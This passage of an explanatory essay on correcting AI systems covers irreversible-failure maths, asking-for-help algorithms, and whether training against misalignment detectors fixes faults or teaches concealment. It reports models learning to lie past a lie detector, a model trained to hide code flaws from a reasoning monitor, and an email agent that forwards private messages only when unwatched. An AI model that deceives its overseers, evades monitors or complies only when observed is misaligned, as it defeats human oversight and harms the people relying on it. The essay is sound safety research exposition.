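so the system is almost certain to fail eventually. If $c_t = 1/(t+1)^2$ instead, each factor is $t(t+2)/(t+1)^2$, and the product is $(T+2)/(2(T+1))$, which tends to one half.

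| Decisions | Survival if the risk is 1/(*t*+1) | If it is 1/(*t*+1)² | If it is always 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 54.5% | 99.999% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 50.0% | 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 50.0% | 36.8% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.00001% | 50.0% | 0.005% |

Over a thousand decisions, a constant but tiny risk is far better than either of the falling risks. In the long run, the probability of survival stays above zero only if the sum of the risks is finite (assuming that no single decision is certain to be fatal). So when failures are irreversible, it is not enough for the risk per decision to approach zero, and the bound of $N/(et)$ on repaired software cannot by itself rule out the case of $1/(t+1)$. The sum must also be small for survival to be likely. Since $S_T \ge 1 - \sum c_t$, an operator can ensure at least a 99% chance of survival by keeping the sum of all future risks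 below 0.01.

Most of the danger in the table comes early, which suggests letting the agent practise first. Suppose the operator withholds irreversible actions for the first 99 decisions, and the risk falls during practice as it would have otherwise. If the risk at decision $t$ is $1/(t+1)^2$, the chance of surviving forever rises from 50% to 99%. If it is $1/(t+1)$, practice only postpones the failure, and the chance of survival falls to 50% by decision 199. The calculation assumes that harmless practice lowers the risk of the first dangerous decision, which people who worry about a first critical attempt deny.

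### Asking before acting

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, make this product the agent's objective. At each step, their agent sees a situation $x_t$ and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action $y$ has a probability $\mu_t(x_t, y)$ of avoiding catastrophe, by which they mean any irreparable harm. If the mentor's policy is $\pi^m$, the agent's regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus its own:

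$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

The agent never observes these probabilities, because in practice people only see whether a catastrophe happened. It learns only from the mentor's answers. Plaut and colleagues want the regret to tend to zero as $T$ grows, while the agent asks about a shrinking share of its decisions.

An answer must therefore be useful in more than one situation. Under the assumption of *local generalization*, the mentor's action for one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. If the agent in situation $x$ copies what the mentor did in $x'$, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most $L$ times the distance between $x$ and $x'$.

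This assumption is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent asks about a shrinking share of its decisions, then in the worst case its regret tends to 1, meaning that the agent almost certainly does not survive even though the mentor certainly would. In their proof, situations are points on a line from 0 to 1, divided into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, with the danger greatest in the middle. The agent cannot infer the safe action in one section from the safe actions in others.

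Suppose $L = 1$, the line has 10,000 sections, and the agent makes a million decisions but asks only 1,000 questions. The questions cover at most a tenth of the sections. In the rest, the agent can only guess, and about half its guesses are wrong. On average, one wrong action in 40,000 is catastrophic. The agent takes about 450,000 wrong actions, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

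The positive result requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. A class with a finite Littlestone dimension qualifies. If situations arrive with enough randomness, a finite *VC dimension* is enough. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. The class of spending limits has a VC dimension of 1, so an agent can learn it when no adversary controls every price.

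For such classes, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm with two parts. One part is Hedge, a relative of the halving algorithm that gives less weight to policies that disagree with the mentor instead of deleting them. Hedge learns from questions asked at random and keeps the number of mistakes low. The other part makes the agent ask the mentor before acting, unless its situation is close enough to an earlier one in which it asked and the mentor took the action it is now considering. Each mistake is therefore close to a case where the same action was right, so it is unlikely to be catastrophic.

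The results are easiest to see when a single number describes each situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their bounds give these figures:

| Decisions | Mistakes | Chance that a mistake is catastrophic | Total added risk | Share of decisions on which the agent asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 3.2% |

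The longer run has ten times as many mistakes but a tenth of the risk. Plaut and colleagues call their target *subconstant* regret, because total regret has to shrink towards zero as the planned run gets longer. The usual target in online learning, *sublinear* regret, only requires the average regret per decision to shrink, which would allow any number of catastrophes if they became rare enough. An operator who plans a longer run has to make the agent more cautious from the start, because risk doesn't disappear as a run goes on.

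### Irreversible worlds

Many tasks require an agent to earn rewards as well as avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) considers such tasks in a world where some changes are permanent. It illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one of two actions leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent cannot find out which is which without trying one.

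Some definitions of regret leave out this loss. If researchers compare the agent with an ideal policy only in the situations the agent reaches, an agent in Hell adds no further regret, since every action there is equally bad. The 2025 paper instead compares two separate runs from the same start, one by the mentor and one by the agent. If the mentor goes to Heaven while the agent goes to Hell, the agent's regret grows with every further step.

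Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent with a mentor can keep this regret sublinear while asking the mentor about a shrinking share of its decisions. Their proof builds on the earlier result by showing that if an algorithm guarantees at most some amount of irreversible damage in every environment of the relevant kind, its regret in reward is at most $T+1$ times that amount. Roughly, the agent has a small chance of ending up somewhere worse than the mentor, where it can lose up to a full run's reward. If the guaranteed amount tends to zero as $T$ grows, the loss per decision does too.

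Whether a failure is irreversible can also depend on whether someone is there to help. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot arm that pushes an object off a table and cannot get it back, though a person can. The paper's algorithm learns to detect and avoid such states, so that the robot asks for help only when it needs it. A robot can learn this from its own failures only because a person is there to undo them.

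### Mentors and unfamiliar situations

Low regret means only that the agent survives about as often as its mentor. If the mentor had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on each decision, it would survive a million decisions 37% of the time, and an agent with almost no regret would do about as badly. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications without one.

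A good mentor also has to be available. If the hypothetical agent asked about 10% of its million daily decisions, and each answer took a minute, answering would be a full day's work for about 208 people. The mentor must answer before the agent acts and must understand the situation well enough to choose safely, which is harder if the agent knows more than the mentor.

The agent has to recognise when a situation is unfamiliar. To do this, the algorithm needs to know only the distance to the nearest relevant case, but it must know it exactly. The 2025 paper compares this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. The right measure of distance also depends on the task. For example, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray usually carries about the same cancer risk as a 3.1 mm spot. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the measure would have to treat those two spots as very different, so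 whoever chose it would need to know about the jump. The same problem arises with the agent that sends out its user's passwords when it reads one particular sentence, because that sentence may look like any other.

The agent also asks much more often when situations are more complex. In the 2025 paper, if $n$ numbers describe each situation, the share of decisions on which the agent asks falls only as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. Ignoring constants, an agent that makes a billion decisions would ask about 39% of them if $n$ were 10, and about 90% if $n$ were 100. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, but suggest that an initial set of examples could greatly reduce the number of questions.

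These theorems improve on the low-stakes argument because they apply even when a single decision can be fatal. But they replace the problem of detecting failures with the problem of detecting unfamiliarity. They also assume that the agent follows the algorithm and always asks when the rule requires it, so they do not cover an agent that avoids asking.

### Making the mistakes in training

An agent without a mentor at hand can still learn about catastrophes if it encounters them in training. Christiano proposed a model of this in 2016 called learning with catastrophes. During training, developers can use an oracle to check whether the agent made a catastrophically bad decision in any record of observations and actions, including an invented one. The agent cannot consult the oracle while acting, and a single real catastrophe means immediate failure.

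With unlimited computation, developers could find and correct failures in a setting where they are harmless. Before each real episode, they would run the agent in every possible environment. If they found a catastrophe, they would add it to the training data as a failure, retrain the agent and search again. The agent would act for real only after a search found no catastrophes. If the agent is a competent learner, the number of corrections is limited, much as in the halving algorithm.

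The search is the obstacle, because an episode with just 100 yes-or-no observations has about 10<sup>30</sup> possible sequences. Christiano suggests replacing the search with an adversary, a second system that learns to construct situations in which the agent fails. The hope is that if the adversary cannot cause a catastrophe, the real world will not either. He doubts this would work on its own. The oracle could also fail, since a powerful system's catastrophic action might look harmless to a human judge.

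*Online Learning 2*, which presents an idea from the researcher Jessica Taylor, shows how a rough guess about which inputs are dangerous can reduce the number of tests needed. Random testing takes about three million inputs for a 95% chance of finding a one-in-a-million failure. If testers instead draw inputs from their best guess at the dangerous cases, and 1 in 100 of these is catastrophic, about 300 tests are enough. The guess must contain what the post calls a grain of truth for every policy under consideration, which is hard to ensure. Failures during training must also be harmless, which they would not be if the system escaped from its simulation.

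*Online Learning 3* removes the separation between training and use. An adversary chooses the examples, and the learner decides when to use a limited number of safe exploration steps. The learner can keep both its regret and its exploration sublinear if it starts with reasonable estimates of how often it needs to check for catastrophes.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* considers cases where developers can use a catastrophe detector to train a model, but running it on every output afterwards is impractical. It aims to estimate the probability that the trained model will behave catastrophically on a given distribution of inputs. Searching for catastrophes and finding none does not provide that estimate. When failures are irreversible, developers also need the estimate before deployment, because they may have no chance to learn from the first failure.

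### Whether early detection is still detection

In Plaut and colleagues' model, the agent flags a situation before it does anything wrong, and the mentor's action replaces the one it would have taken. The mentor's action then becomes training data, so the agent learns without having to fail first. If we treat the agent and mentor as one system, we could reasonably call this prevention.

The method still depends on a detector. Its check for unfamiliar situations can miss some of them and raise false alarms. If the operator removed this check, the agent would still make mistakes, and they would be more dangerous because they would no longer stay close to known cases. The agent does not have an aligned disposition in the sense of the fourth grade. The method gives up correction after the fact, which cannot repair a failure that has already destroyed what mattered.

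For operators, when a detector acts therefore matters as much as its miss rate. An asynchronous monitor like OpenAI's cannot directly prevent an irreversible action, however accurate it is. A classifier that checks commands before they run can, unless it misses the command. Suppose an agent proposes one command a year that would cause an irreversible failure, and the classifier independently misses each with a probability of 17%, the rate that Anthropic measured on overreaching commands. The chance of avoiding such a failure for ten years is about 16%. Raising it to 99% would require a miss rate of about 0.1%.

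## Whether correction leaves behind the failures that detectors miss

The bounds on repair assume that finding some faults doesn't make the others harder to find. That assumption can fail through *selection*, when developers discard the systems that a detector flags and keep the rest, or through *optimisation*, when they train a system until the detector stops flagging it. The two can leave very different systems behind, so selection isn't just a gentler form of optimisation.

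### Discarding flagged models

Suppose a company trains many candidate models. Half are aligned, 45% are misaligned in ways its detector always flags, and 5% in ways it never flags. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* uses the same three groups and calls the misaligned ones weak and strong schemers, because it is about models that deceive their overseers.

If the company discards every flagged model, 55 out of every 100 remain, and 50 of those are aligned. The aligned share rises from 50% to 91%. The share with hidden misalignment also rises, from 5% to 9%, although the number of such models stays at five. Running the detector again changes nothing, since it flags none of the 55. Training replacements doesn't help either, because the replacements that pass have the same mix. To raise the aligned share above 91%, the company needs a different detector or better ways of training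 models.

Real detectors pass some misaligned models and fail some aligned ones. In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, Matt MacDermott imagines developers whose training ideas produce an aligned model only 10% of the time. They have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. Out of 100 models, nine aligned and nine misaligned ones pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. On average, the developers train between five and six models to get one that passes.

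This calculation treats each training idea as an independent attempt, but one reader objected that the ideas probably succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all of them work and a 90% chance that none do. A model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. Each discarded model is evidence that the ideas are bad, so the chance falls to 10% if the first model fails and the second passes, and to about 1% if the first two fail and the third passes.

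### Repairs that only hide the cause

Suppose the company repairs its flagged models instead of discarding them. Let $q$ be the share of repairs that fix the cause of the misalignment. The other repairs only teach the model to behave in ways the detector misses. The share of models that are aligned is then $0.5 + 0.45q$.

| What the company does with flagged models | Aligned | Misaligned, flagged | Misaligned, hidden |
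|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps them | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| Discards them | 91% | 0% | 9% |
| Repairs them, *q* = 0.8 | 86% | 0% | 14% |
| Repairs them, *q* = 0.95 | 93% | 0% | 7% |

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured $q$ for deployed models, and much of the disagreement about correction is about how large $q$ is.

Repair gives a higher share of aligned models than discarding only if $q$ is above 91%, because a company that discards a flagged model and trains new ones until one passes gets an aligned model 10 times out of 11. Repair is much cheaper, though, so a company may prefer it even when $q$ is lower.

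The company could also leave the flagged models as they are and keep monitoring them with the detector. Suppose a model with hidden misalignment does $k$ times as much harm, on average, as one the detector can flag. Each repair removes one detectable model and creates $1-q$ hidden ones on average, so repair reduces harm only if $k(1-q) < 1$. Hidden misalignment therefore has to be less than five times as harmful if $q = 0.8$, and less than twenty times as harmful if $q = 0.95$. If the detector can stop a failure before it does damage, $k$ could easily exceed both limits.

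*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* sets a stricter standard, which is that training must not make a strong schemer more likely. Let $R$ be the factor by which training multiplies the ratio of aligned models to strong schemers. The condition is

$$R \ge 1 + \frac{P(\text{weak schemer})}{P(\text{aligned})}.$$

In the example, $R$ has to be at least 1.9, which requires every repair to fix the cause. The condition also implies that developers should be more reluctant to train against a monitor if it flags many separately trained models, because each of those could become a strong schemer. The condition doesn't count the benefit of the models that repair does fix. With $q = 0.95$, repair fails the condition even though it cuts the total share of misaligned models from 50% to 7%. The post allows for exceptions, such as when a developer will soon have to rely on a model completely,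 so even a weak schemer could be catastrophic.

MacDermott gives a reason to expect a low $q$. A misaligned model that fails a test may need only a small change to pass it, while becoming aligned may take a large one. In his example, he expects about 10% of models trained against the test to be aligned, the same share as without the test. He compares this to looking for a French speaker. Alice asks passers-by to translate a sentence, and the first one who succeeds probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster offering a million pounds for a translation of the same sentence, so the first passer-by looks it up.

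*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* replies that training can also raise the share of aligned models. By Bayes' rule,

$$\text{odds after passing} = \text{odds before the test} \times \frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{misaligned})}.$$

Training on a test may reduce the last fraction to 1, which makes the test worthless. But if the training also raised the aligned share from 10% to 60%, the company would do better than the 50% it would get by discarding failures. According to the post, such an increase is most plausible early in training, when a model is too weak to fake a good result and its values are still forming. Training on the same test could therefore fix a model at that stage but lead a more capable one to hide its failures.

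The share $q$ also applies to separate faults within one model. Suppose the invented agent has 100 equally frequent faults, and its detector can at first catch them all. With $q = 0.95$, repair hides five of them from the detector, so the agent would then fail five times a day for as long as it ran.

### Training with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested when training against a detector stops a model from lying and when it only hides the lying. They built a set of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

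Cundy and Gleave's detector looked for signs of lying in the internal activity of a language model, mostly Llama-3.1-8B. They trained it on 5% of the examples and used it to label the rest. The labels imitated human raters who prefer a convincing lie to the truth, so a lie the detector missed was worth 2 points, a truthful answer 1 point, and a lie it caught −1 point. They then trained models on these preferences with two common methods. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question and learns from their scores. In DPO, it learns from existing pairs of preferred and rejected answers, so it has little chance to discover new ways of lying.

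| Training method | Share of lies the detector caught during labelling | Share of the trained model's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the trained models lied in more than 85% of their answers if the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, but were mostly honest if it caught more than 90%. With DPO, lying increased more gradually as the detector got worse, and stayed below 25% at realistic catch rates.

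If a detector catches a random share $d$ of lies, the average lie earns $2(1-d) - d$ points, which exceeds the 1 point for honesty only when $d$ is below one third. The GRPO models lied even at much higher catch rates because they had learned which lies get past the detector.

The third factor was KL regularisation, a penalty for moving away from the model's starting point. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a weak penalty produced models that told undetected lies about 90% of the time. A strong penalty reduced lying to nearly zero. When the penalty was very weak, the model answered every question with the same evasive template.

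Cundy and Gleave used one dataset, simulated raters and fairly small models that their developers had already trained to be honest. They think lies may be easier to detect in a larger model's internal activity, but that the model may also need fewer examples to learn how to evade the detector. Their results suggest that $q$ depends heavily on the training method, and that a small decline in a detector's accuracy can cause training to teach a model to hide its lies instead of to stop lying.

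Researchers have also found that training against monitors of a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), can teach the model to keep misbehaving without writing down its intentions. Several newer results limit how far this generalises. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a survey of both sides of the debate, describes a framework by Kaufmann and colleagues that sorts rewards by whether they conflict. Concealment appeared when one reward favoured an output and another penalised the reasoning that led to it. If the two rewards are unrelated, monitoring should work as well as before, and if they agree, it should improve.

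The survey also describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model to hide flaws in code. The model learned to use its reasoning to get past a single monitor. But when one monitor read the code and a second read both the code and the reasoning, the model could not use its reasoning to hide more flaws without alerting the second monitor. A repair may be more likely to fix the cause of a failure if every way of hiding that cause triggers some detector.

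OpenAI provided a test when it accidentally let some of its training graders see models' written reasoning. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examines OpenAI's analysis of the accident. A score for how easily monitors could use the reasoning stayed fairly constant through the affected training. Redwood calls this moderately strong evidence that the accident did no important damage, since it rules out a very large effect, though not a small one.

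Other researchers are trying to protect or restore monitorability. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) rewards a model for reasoning that carries more information about its output, and finds that monitors generally become more accurate as this information increases. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) uses a similar measure in further training to try to recover monitorability a model has lost. A model trained this way would be easier to monitor, but it could still be misaligned.

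### Drift over many rounds

Even a high $q$ may not be enough if models keep needing repair. Suppose a company starts with only aligned models. In each round of new training, 1% of the aligned models become misaligned in a way the detector flags, and the company repairs them with $q = 0.95$. Each round therefore leaves one in 2,000 of the aligned models with hidden misalignment. If nothing ever exposes it, 39% of the models are misaligned after 1,000 rounds, and the share keeps rising towards 100%. The only change in the detector's reports would be a slow fall in the number of flags.

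The drift depends on new misalignment continuing to appear, some repairs hiding it, and nothing exposing it later. But if a second detector exposed just 1% of the hidden cases each round, and the company repaired those equally well, the hidden share would level off at about 5%.

*Norms at a Price* explains why a company might produce this drift without intending to. Developers deploy a model, look for failures, add what they find to their tests and rewards, and retrain. This removes only the behaviour they caught, so whatever they missed stays in the model. Each round can also teach the model more about what a test looks like. The process may still produce aligned models, but it selects for passing detection. The argument is weaker if the detector's misses are random, because the detector may catch in one round what it missed in the last.

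*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates a similar process. Each model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has a test score and a true value. Models that do better on the test contribute more to the next generation. In one version, beneficial and deceptive beliefs score equally well on average and neutral beliefs score lower, so selection removes the neutral beliefs and keeps the other two kinds. When 10% of the initial beliefs came from the deceptive group, 32% of the final beliefs were harmful but scored well. The second figure also counts harmful beliefs from the other groups, so the two are not strictly comparable.

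In a simpler version of the simulation, Eicher found that selecting more strongly for test scores mainly made the population settle faster. The final share of deceptive beliefs stayed between 19% and 21%. That share fell when test scores matched true value more closely, and it reached zero when the match was perfect. In the most complex version, deception fell significantly only when the evaluators improved, the tests changed over time and new beliefs kept entering the population. The simulation can't establish how often real training meets its assumptions.

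Drift can also come from training that has nothing to do with the detector. The survey on monitors summarises the researcher Steven Byrnes's argument that if a system keeps learning throughout its use and is rewarded only for results, this learning will gradually dilute the good character that earlier training gave it. The survey suggests in response that developers could repeat the character training as the system learns, much as people interpret new experience through values they already hold. Byrnes objects that somebody or something has to judge the system's character. Strong training against a judge that never changes may teach the system to fool it, while weak training may not be enough to counteract the drift.

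### Deterrence and conditional compliance

A system might also behave well because it gains nothing by misbehaving. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from the economist Gary Becker's 1968 theory of crime, in which offenders weigh the gain from an offence against the risk of punishment. Its model has a *solver*, which answers questions, and an *auditor*, which decides whether to check the answers. The paper uses the language of incentives only to describe which behaviour training makes more likely, so the solver need not think about punishment.

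Let $\Omega$ be the solver's gain from a misaligned answer, $D$ the difference between its reward for an aligned answer and its reward when an audit catches a misaligned one, and $a$ the probability of an audit. An aligned answer pays better when $aD > \Omega$. The auditor earns $r$ for catching a misaligned answer, pays $c$ for each audit, and loses $f$ for a false alarm. If a share $p$ of answers is aligned, an audit is worthwhile when $(1-p)r - pf > c$. Neither side can gain by changing its behaviour when

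$$a = \frac{\Omega}{D}, \qquad p = \frac{r-c}{r+f}.$$

The solver's penalty appears only in the formula for the audit rate. Suppose $\Omega = 1$, $D = 5$, $r = 10$, $c = 1$ and $f = 0$. The auditor then checks 20% of answers, and 90% of answers are aligned. If the penalty increases so that $D = 10$, the auditor checks 10% of answers, but the aligned share is still 90%. Halving the cost of an audit raises the aligned share to 95%. The failure rate at this equilibrium is bounded, but it stays above zero as long as audits cost anything.

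The balance is also generally unstable. If the solver became perfectly aligned, the auditor would have nothing to catch and would stop checking, which would make misaligned answers advantageous again. Agarwal and colleagues therefore change the rewards during training. In their experiment, a small language model either wrote a program or declined to answer, and a second model tried to write a test that exposed a bug. A controller chose among eight sets of rewards and increasingly favoured those that had worked well on separate tasks.

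The share of all samples in which the solver submitted a wrong program fell from 62% to 29%. With fixed rewards, or with the solver trained alone, the share ended at 60% or more. On 400 tasks from a different benchmark, it was 57%, compared with 84% under a simple fixed reward, but the solver declined many more of these tasks and solved fewer. Agarwal and colleagues ran each version only once, and programming is a favourable case because running a program shows whether it works.

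If the solver weighed the chance of an audit each time it answered, it would not have an aligned disposition, because without audits $a$ is zero and misaligned answers always benefit it. But the experiment doesn't show that the solver learned to do this. It answered before the auditor acted, and its own answers improved, whether or not the auditor caught the remaining errors. Behavior learned under audits can persist after they stop, just as a driver may keep to the speed limit on a road without cameras.

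*Norms at a Price* makes the same point about training that Santos-Grueiro makes about tests: observed behaviour cannot establish whether a model has learned to comply unconditionally or only when watched. Its example is an email agent that never forwards private messages while somebody reviews its traffic, but forwards some to rescue a stalled negotiation once the review stops. Unconditional compliance is simpler to learn because the agent doesn't need to estimate whether anyone is watching, but conditional compliance reuses capable models' existing ability to adapt to context. The paper takes no position on which consideration matters more.

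It also argues that disguised tests don't solve the problem, because a model can learn what distinguishes them from unobserved use. That argument is less convincing for random audits. If the operator picks actions for review at random after the agent has taken them, the agent can't tell beforehand which ones will be reviewed and can respond only to the overall chance of review. Random audits help only if reviewers recognise a failure when they see it and the operator can tolerate discovering it late.

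Compliance that depends on the risk of being caught is therefore not an aligned disposition, but it can still be useful. *Norms at a Price* points out that companies often obey the law only because someone enforces it, and that societies respond with compliance departments, licences and inspections. An operator with a deterred agent likewise has to keep the detector running. Ordinary faults cause failures whether or not anyone is watching, so a sample of observed work is a fair guide to the rest. But a deterred agent fails mostly where nobody is watching, which makes its observed failure rate a poor guide to its unobserved one.

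### Detectors kept out of training

Developers can keep some detectors out of training and use them only to check the results. These detectors stay informative because training never rewarded the model for evading them. Cundy and Gleave recommend this as a check on any detector that helps with labelling. Their data suggest that evasion can be incomplete. Almost all the lies from the GRPO model in the table scored low enough to pass the training detector, but many still scored much higher than truthful answers. A stricter threshold would have exposed those lies but would also have caused more false alarms.

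Developers can also estimate $q$ with a held-out detector. Suppose they repair 100 flagged failures until the first detector flags nothing, and the held-out detector then finds that 5 of the causes remain. If it catches half of all hidden causes, about 10 remain and $q$ is 0.9. If it catches only a tenth of them, about 50 remain and $q$ is 0.5. The developers can't tell which estimate is right unless they know how often the held-out detector misses what the first one misses, and detectors for the same kind of failure tend to miss the same cases. In the discussion of *When should we train against a scheming monitor?*, one reader doubted that anyone can currently find enough independent monitors to make the estimate, and advised keeping monitors as far from training as possible.

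The held-out check also becomes less independent with use. If a model fails it and the developers adjust the training until the model passes, they have begun to optimise against that detector too. MacDermott accepts that developers who use validation results to choose their next idea are doing more than random selection, but he notes that in ordinary machine learning this causes far fewer problems than training on the validation data directly. The survey on monitors reports a related suggestion from the researcher Neel Nanda that developers who train against a fixed detector of internal activity can probably build a new one afterwards that still works. If they keep updating the detector during training, however, the model may lose the internal signals that any such detector needs.

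Developers can do more with a detected failure than penalize it. In *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, Redwood Research argues that detection lets developers study ways to prevent or remove misalignment, and that this works better the more robust the detector is. If developers can reproduce a failure, they can change one circumstance at a time to see which ones matter. If the gym agent's developers had done this, they could have learned how far its fault extended beyond gym bookings. They could then have tested a proposed fix on cases they hadn't used to design it.

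Once developers find the cause of a failure, they may not need to penalise the model. If a coding agent cheats because a badly written test accepts a fake solution, the developers can correct the test, which removes the reward for cheating without rewarding concealment. The survey on monitors suggests another approach for faults in the model itself. A second model describes the misbehaviour at several levels of generality, and the developers turn those descriptions into principles for further training. This training is meant to cover related failures that the detector would have missed.

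Finding and fixing the cause of a failure works best when the failure is frequent and each instance is harmless, as with exaggerated claims about finished work, because developers have many cases for studying the cause and testing a fix. It works much less well for a deliberate deception that a detector catches only once. If developers cannot reproduce the deception and the detector finds no further cases, they cannot tell whether they removed the cause or the model became better at hiding its deception.

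## Whether a nearly aligned system can be corrected the rest of the way

The systems discussed so far have at best done nothing to help find their faults and at worst been trained to hide them. Correction would be easier if the system helped. Suppose the gym agent underestimates how much its user minds pushing a stranger out of a queue. If it also takes into account that it may be wrong about him, and that he would want such an error fixed, it can ask him before it cancels anyone's booking.

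A system is *corrigible* if it is disposed to accept its overseers' corrections and not obstruct them. The best argument that correction can produce an aligned disposition is that a corrigible system helps remove its own remaining errors.

### The basin of attraction

In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) uses "corrigible" broadly to describe a system that helps people find out whether they built the right system, fix their mistakes, stay informed and keep control of their resources. He considers a series of AI systems, each helping to design the next. A system will generally prefer successors that share its preferences, so if it has a distorted version of what its overseer wants, its successors inherit the distortion. A corrigible system instead prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences. It may know these only roughly, but it knows that the overseer would prefer a better approximation.

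Many different imperfect systems would then move towards the same good end. Mathematicians call the set of starting points from which a process reaches the same end a *basin of attraction*. If the basin is broad, developers don't have to specify human values exactly, because the system only has to start somewhere inside it. Christiano compares the usual picture of alignment to walking along a balance beam, where any slip is fatal, and his own picture to walking along the bottom of a ravine.

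All this requires the system to start out corrigible, which he expects to be fairly easy. He has in mind an agent that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, including the preference to be able to correct it. When the overseer presses the off button, this agent turns off because the overseer wants it to. It doesn't need a detailed model of human values to predict that people dislike being lied to, and its predictions should get better as it becomes more capable. An agent that accepts correction only because it shares the overseer's long-term goals would be much more fragile, since a slight difference between their goals could make them adversaries.

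Christiano says the argument is informal. He accepts that some small changes to a system could still push it out of the basin, and that his case for corrigibility mostly covers situations like those in training. Learned corrigibility can also fail in the same ways as anything else a system learns.

Max Harms proposes making corrigibility a system's only goal. The system would try to empower one person, its *principal*, without manipulating that person. Most goals give a system a reason to resist modification, since a modified system might stop pursuing them. Harms argues that corrigibility does not, so an almost corrigible system should help its developers make it fully corrigible. Gillen (2025) argues in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* that when the principal and the system work together on the next version, only the principal's wishes stop the system from "fixing"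 that version to suit itself. The system therefore has an incentive to let the principal make certain mistakes, which the ban on manipulation must be strong enough to overcome.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who introduced the concept of corrigibility, meant something different by it. His corrigible system would understand that it may be flawed, so it would flag anything strange and avoid drastic actions. In this version, as Gillen points out, there is no basin around corrigibility itself. Designers have to get that one property right in advance, and it then lets them correct everything else. Yudkowsky worries that a system might seem corrigible while it is less capable than people, then behave differently once it reconsiders the same principle with greater intelligence. Christiano replies that corrigibility would shape how the system reasons rather than be a principle it explicitly reconsiders.

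### The corrector's own bias

A simple model shows what the basin argument does and doesn't deliver. It is only an illustration, because it reduces everything that could be wrong with a system to one number. Let $e_n$ be the system's error after $n$ rounds of correction, where zero means perfectly aligned. Each round leaves a share $c$ of the old error and adds a bias $b$, because the people or systems doing the correcting are themselves slightly wrong:

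$$e_{n+1} = c\,e_n + b.$$

With $c = 0.5$, $b = 0.02$ and a starting error of 0.4, the error runs 0.4, 0.22, 0.13, 0.085 and so on. It stops changing when $e = ce + b$, which gives

$$e = \frac{b}{1-c} = 0.04.$$

The system's error approaches 0.04 from any starting point, so the basin exists, but its lowest point is not at zero. Each round moves the system halfway to a target that is 0.04 away from the right one. If the correctors mistake that target for the right one, correcting faster (a smaller $c$, which then comes with a larger $b$) only gets the system there sooner. A system that started with an error of 0.01 would get worse, because its correctors would move it towards their mistaken target.

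| Rounds | Each system copies the last one, with new errors (*c* = 1) | Corrigible, constant bias | Corrigible, bias halves every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.085 | 0.065 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.040 | 0.0008 |

In this model, corrigibility keeps the error bounded, where it would otherwise grow without limit. This is a large improvement, but corrigibility leads to an aligned disposition only if the correctors' bias also shrinks to zero.

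### Whether the overseer's values need a basin too

Dai (2022), in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, objects that the overseer and the corrigible system together form an agent, which may be acting on a distorted version of what the overseer would value on reflection. Overseers may give too much weight to a current ideology, avoid arguments against their moral beliefs, or be careless about new dangers, such as messages that an AI has optimised to persuade them. A corrigible system is safe in the long run only if these mistakes shrink as well. If they do, Dai adds, the same process would also correct errors in an AI that learns human values directly, so corrigibility loses part of the advantage that Christiano claimed for it.

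One reader of Dai's essay replied that the overseer stays roughly the same while the AI systems change. The same person oversees every system in the series, whereas a series of ordinary self-improving systems would copy each other's errors. The second and third columns of the table show this difference in the model. Having a stable overseer is a good reason to expect the error to stay bounded, but it doesn't remove the bias.

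Another reader suggested that the basin is narrow in some directions and wide in others. A system that looks for mistakes in its own reasoning, using its current best idea of what a mistake is, may remove them faster than it adds new ones if people start it carefully enough. Dai doubted that they would, since by his generous estimate the equivalent of three people worked full-time on how people should reason about their values in relation to AI. A third reader argued that mistakes are catastrophic only if they become permanent, and that corrigibility keeps them open to revision. Dai answered that overseers who dislike criticism could still use a corrigible system to make their mistakes permanent.

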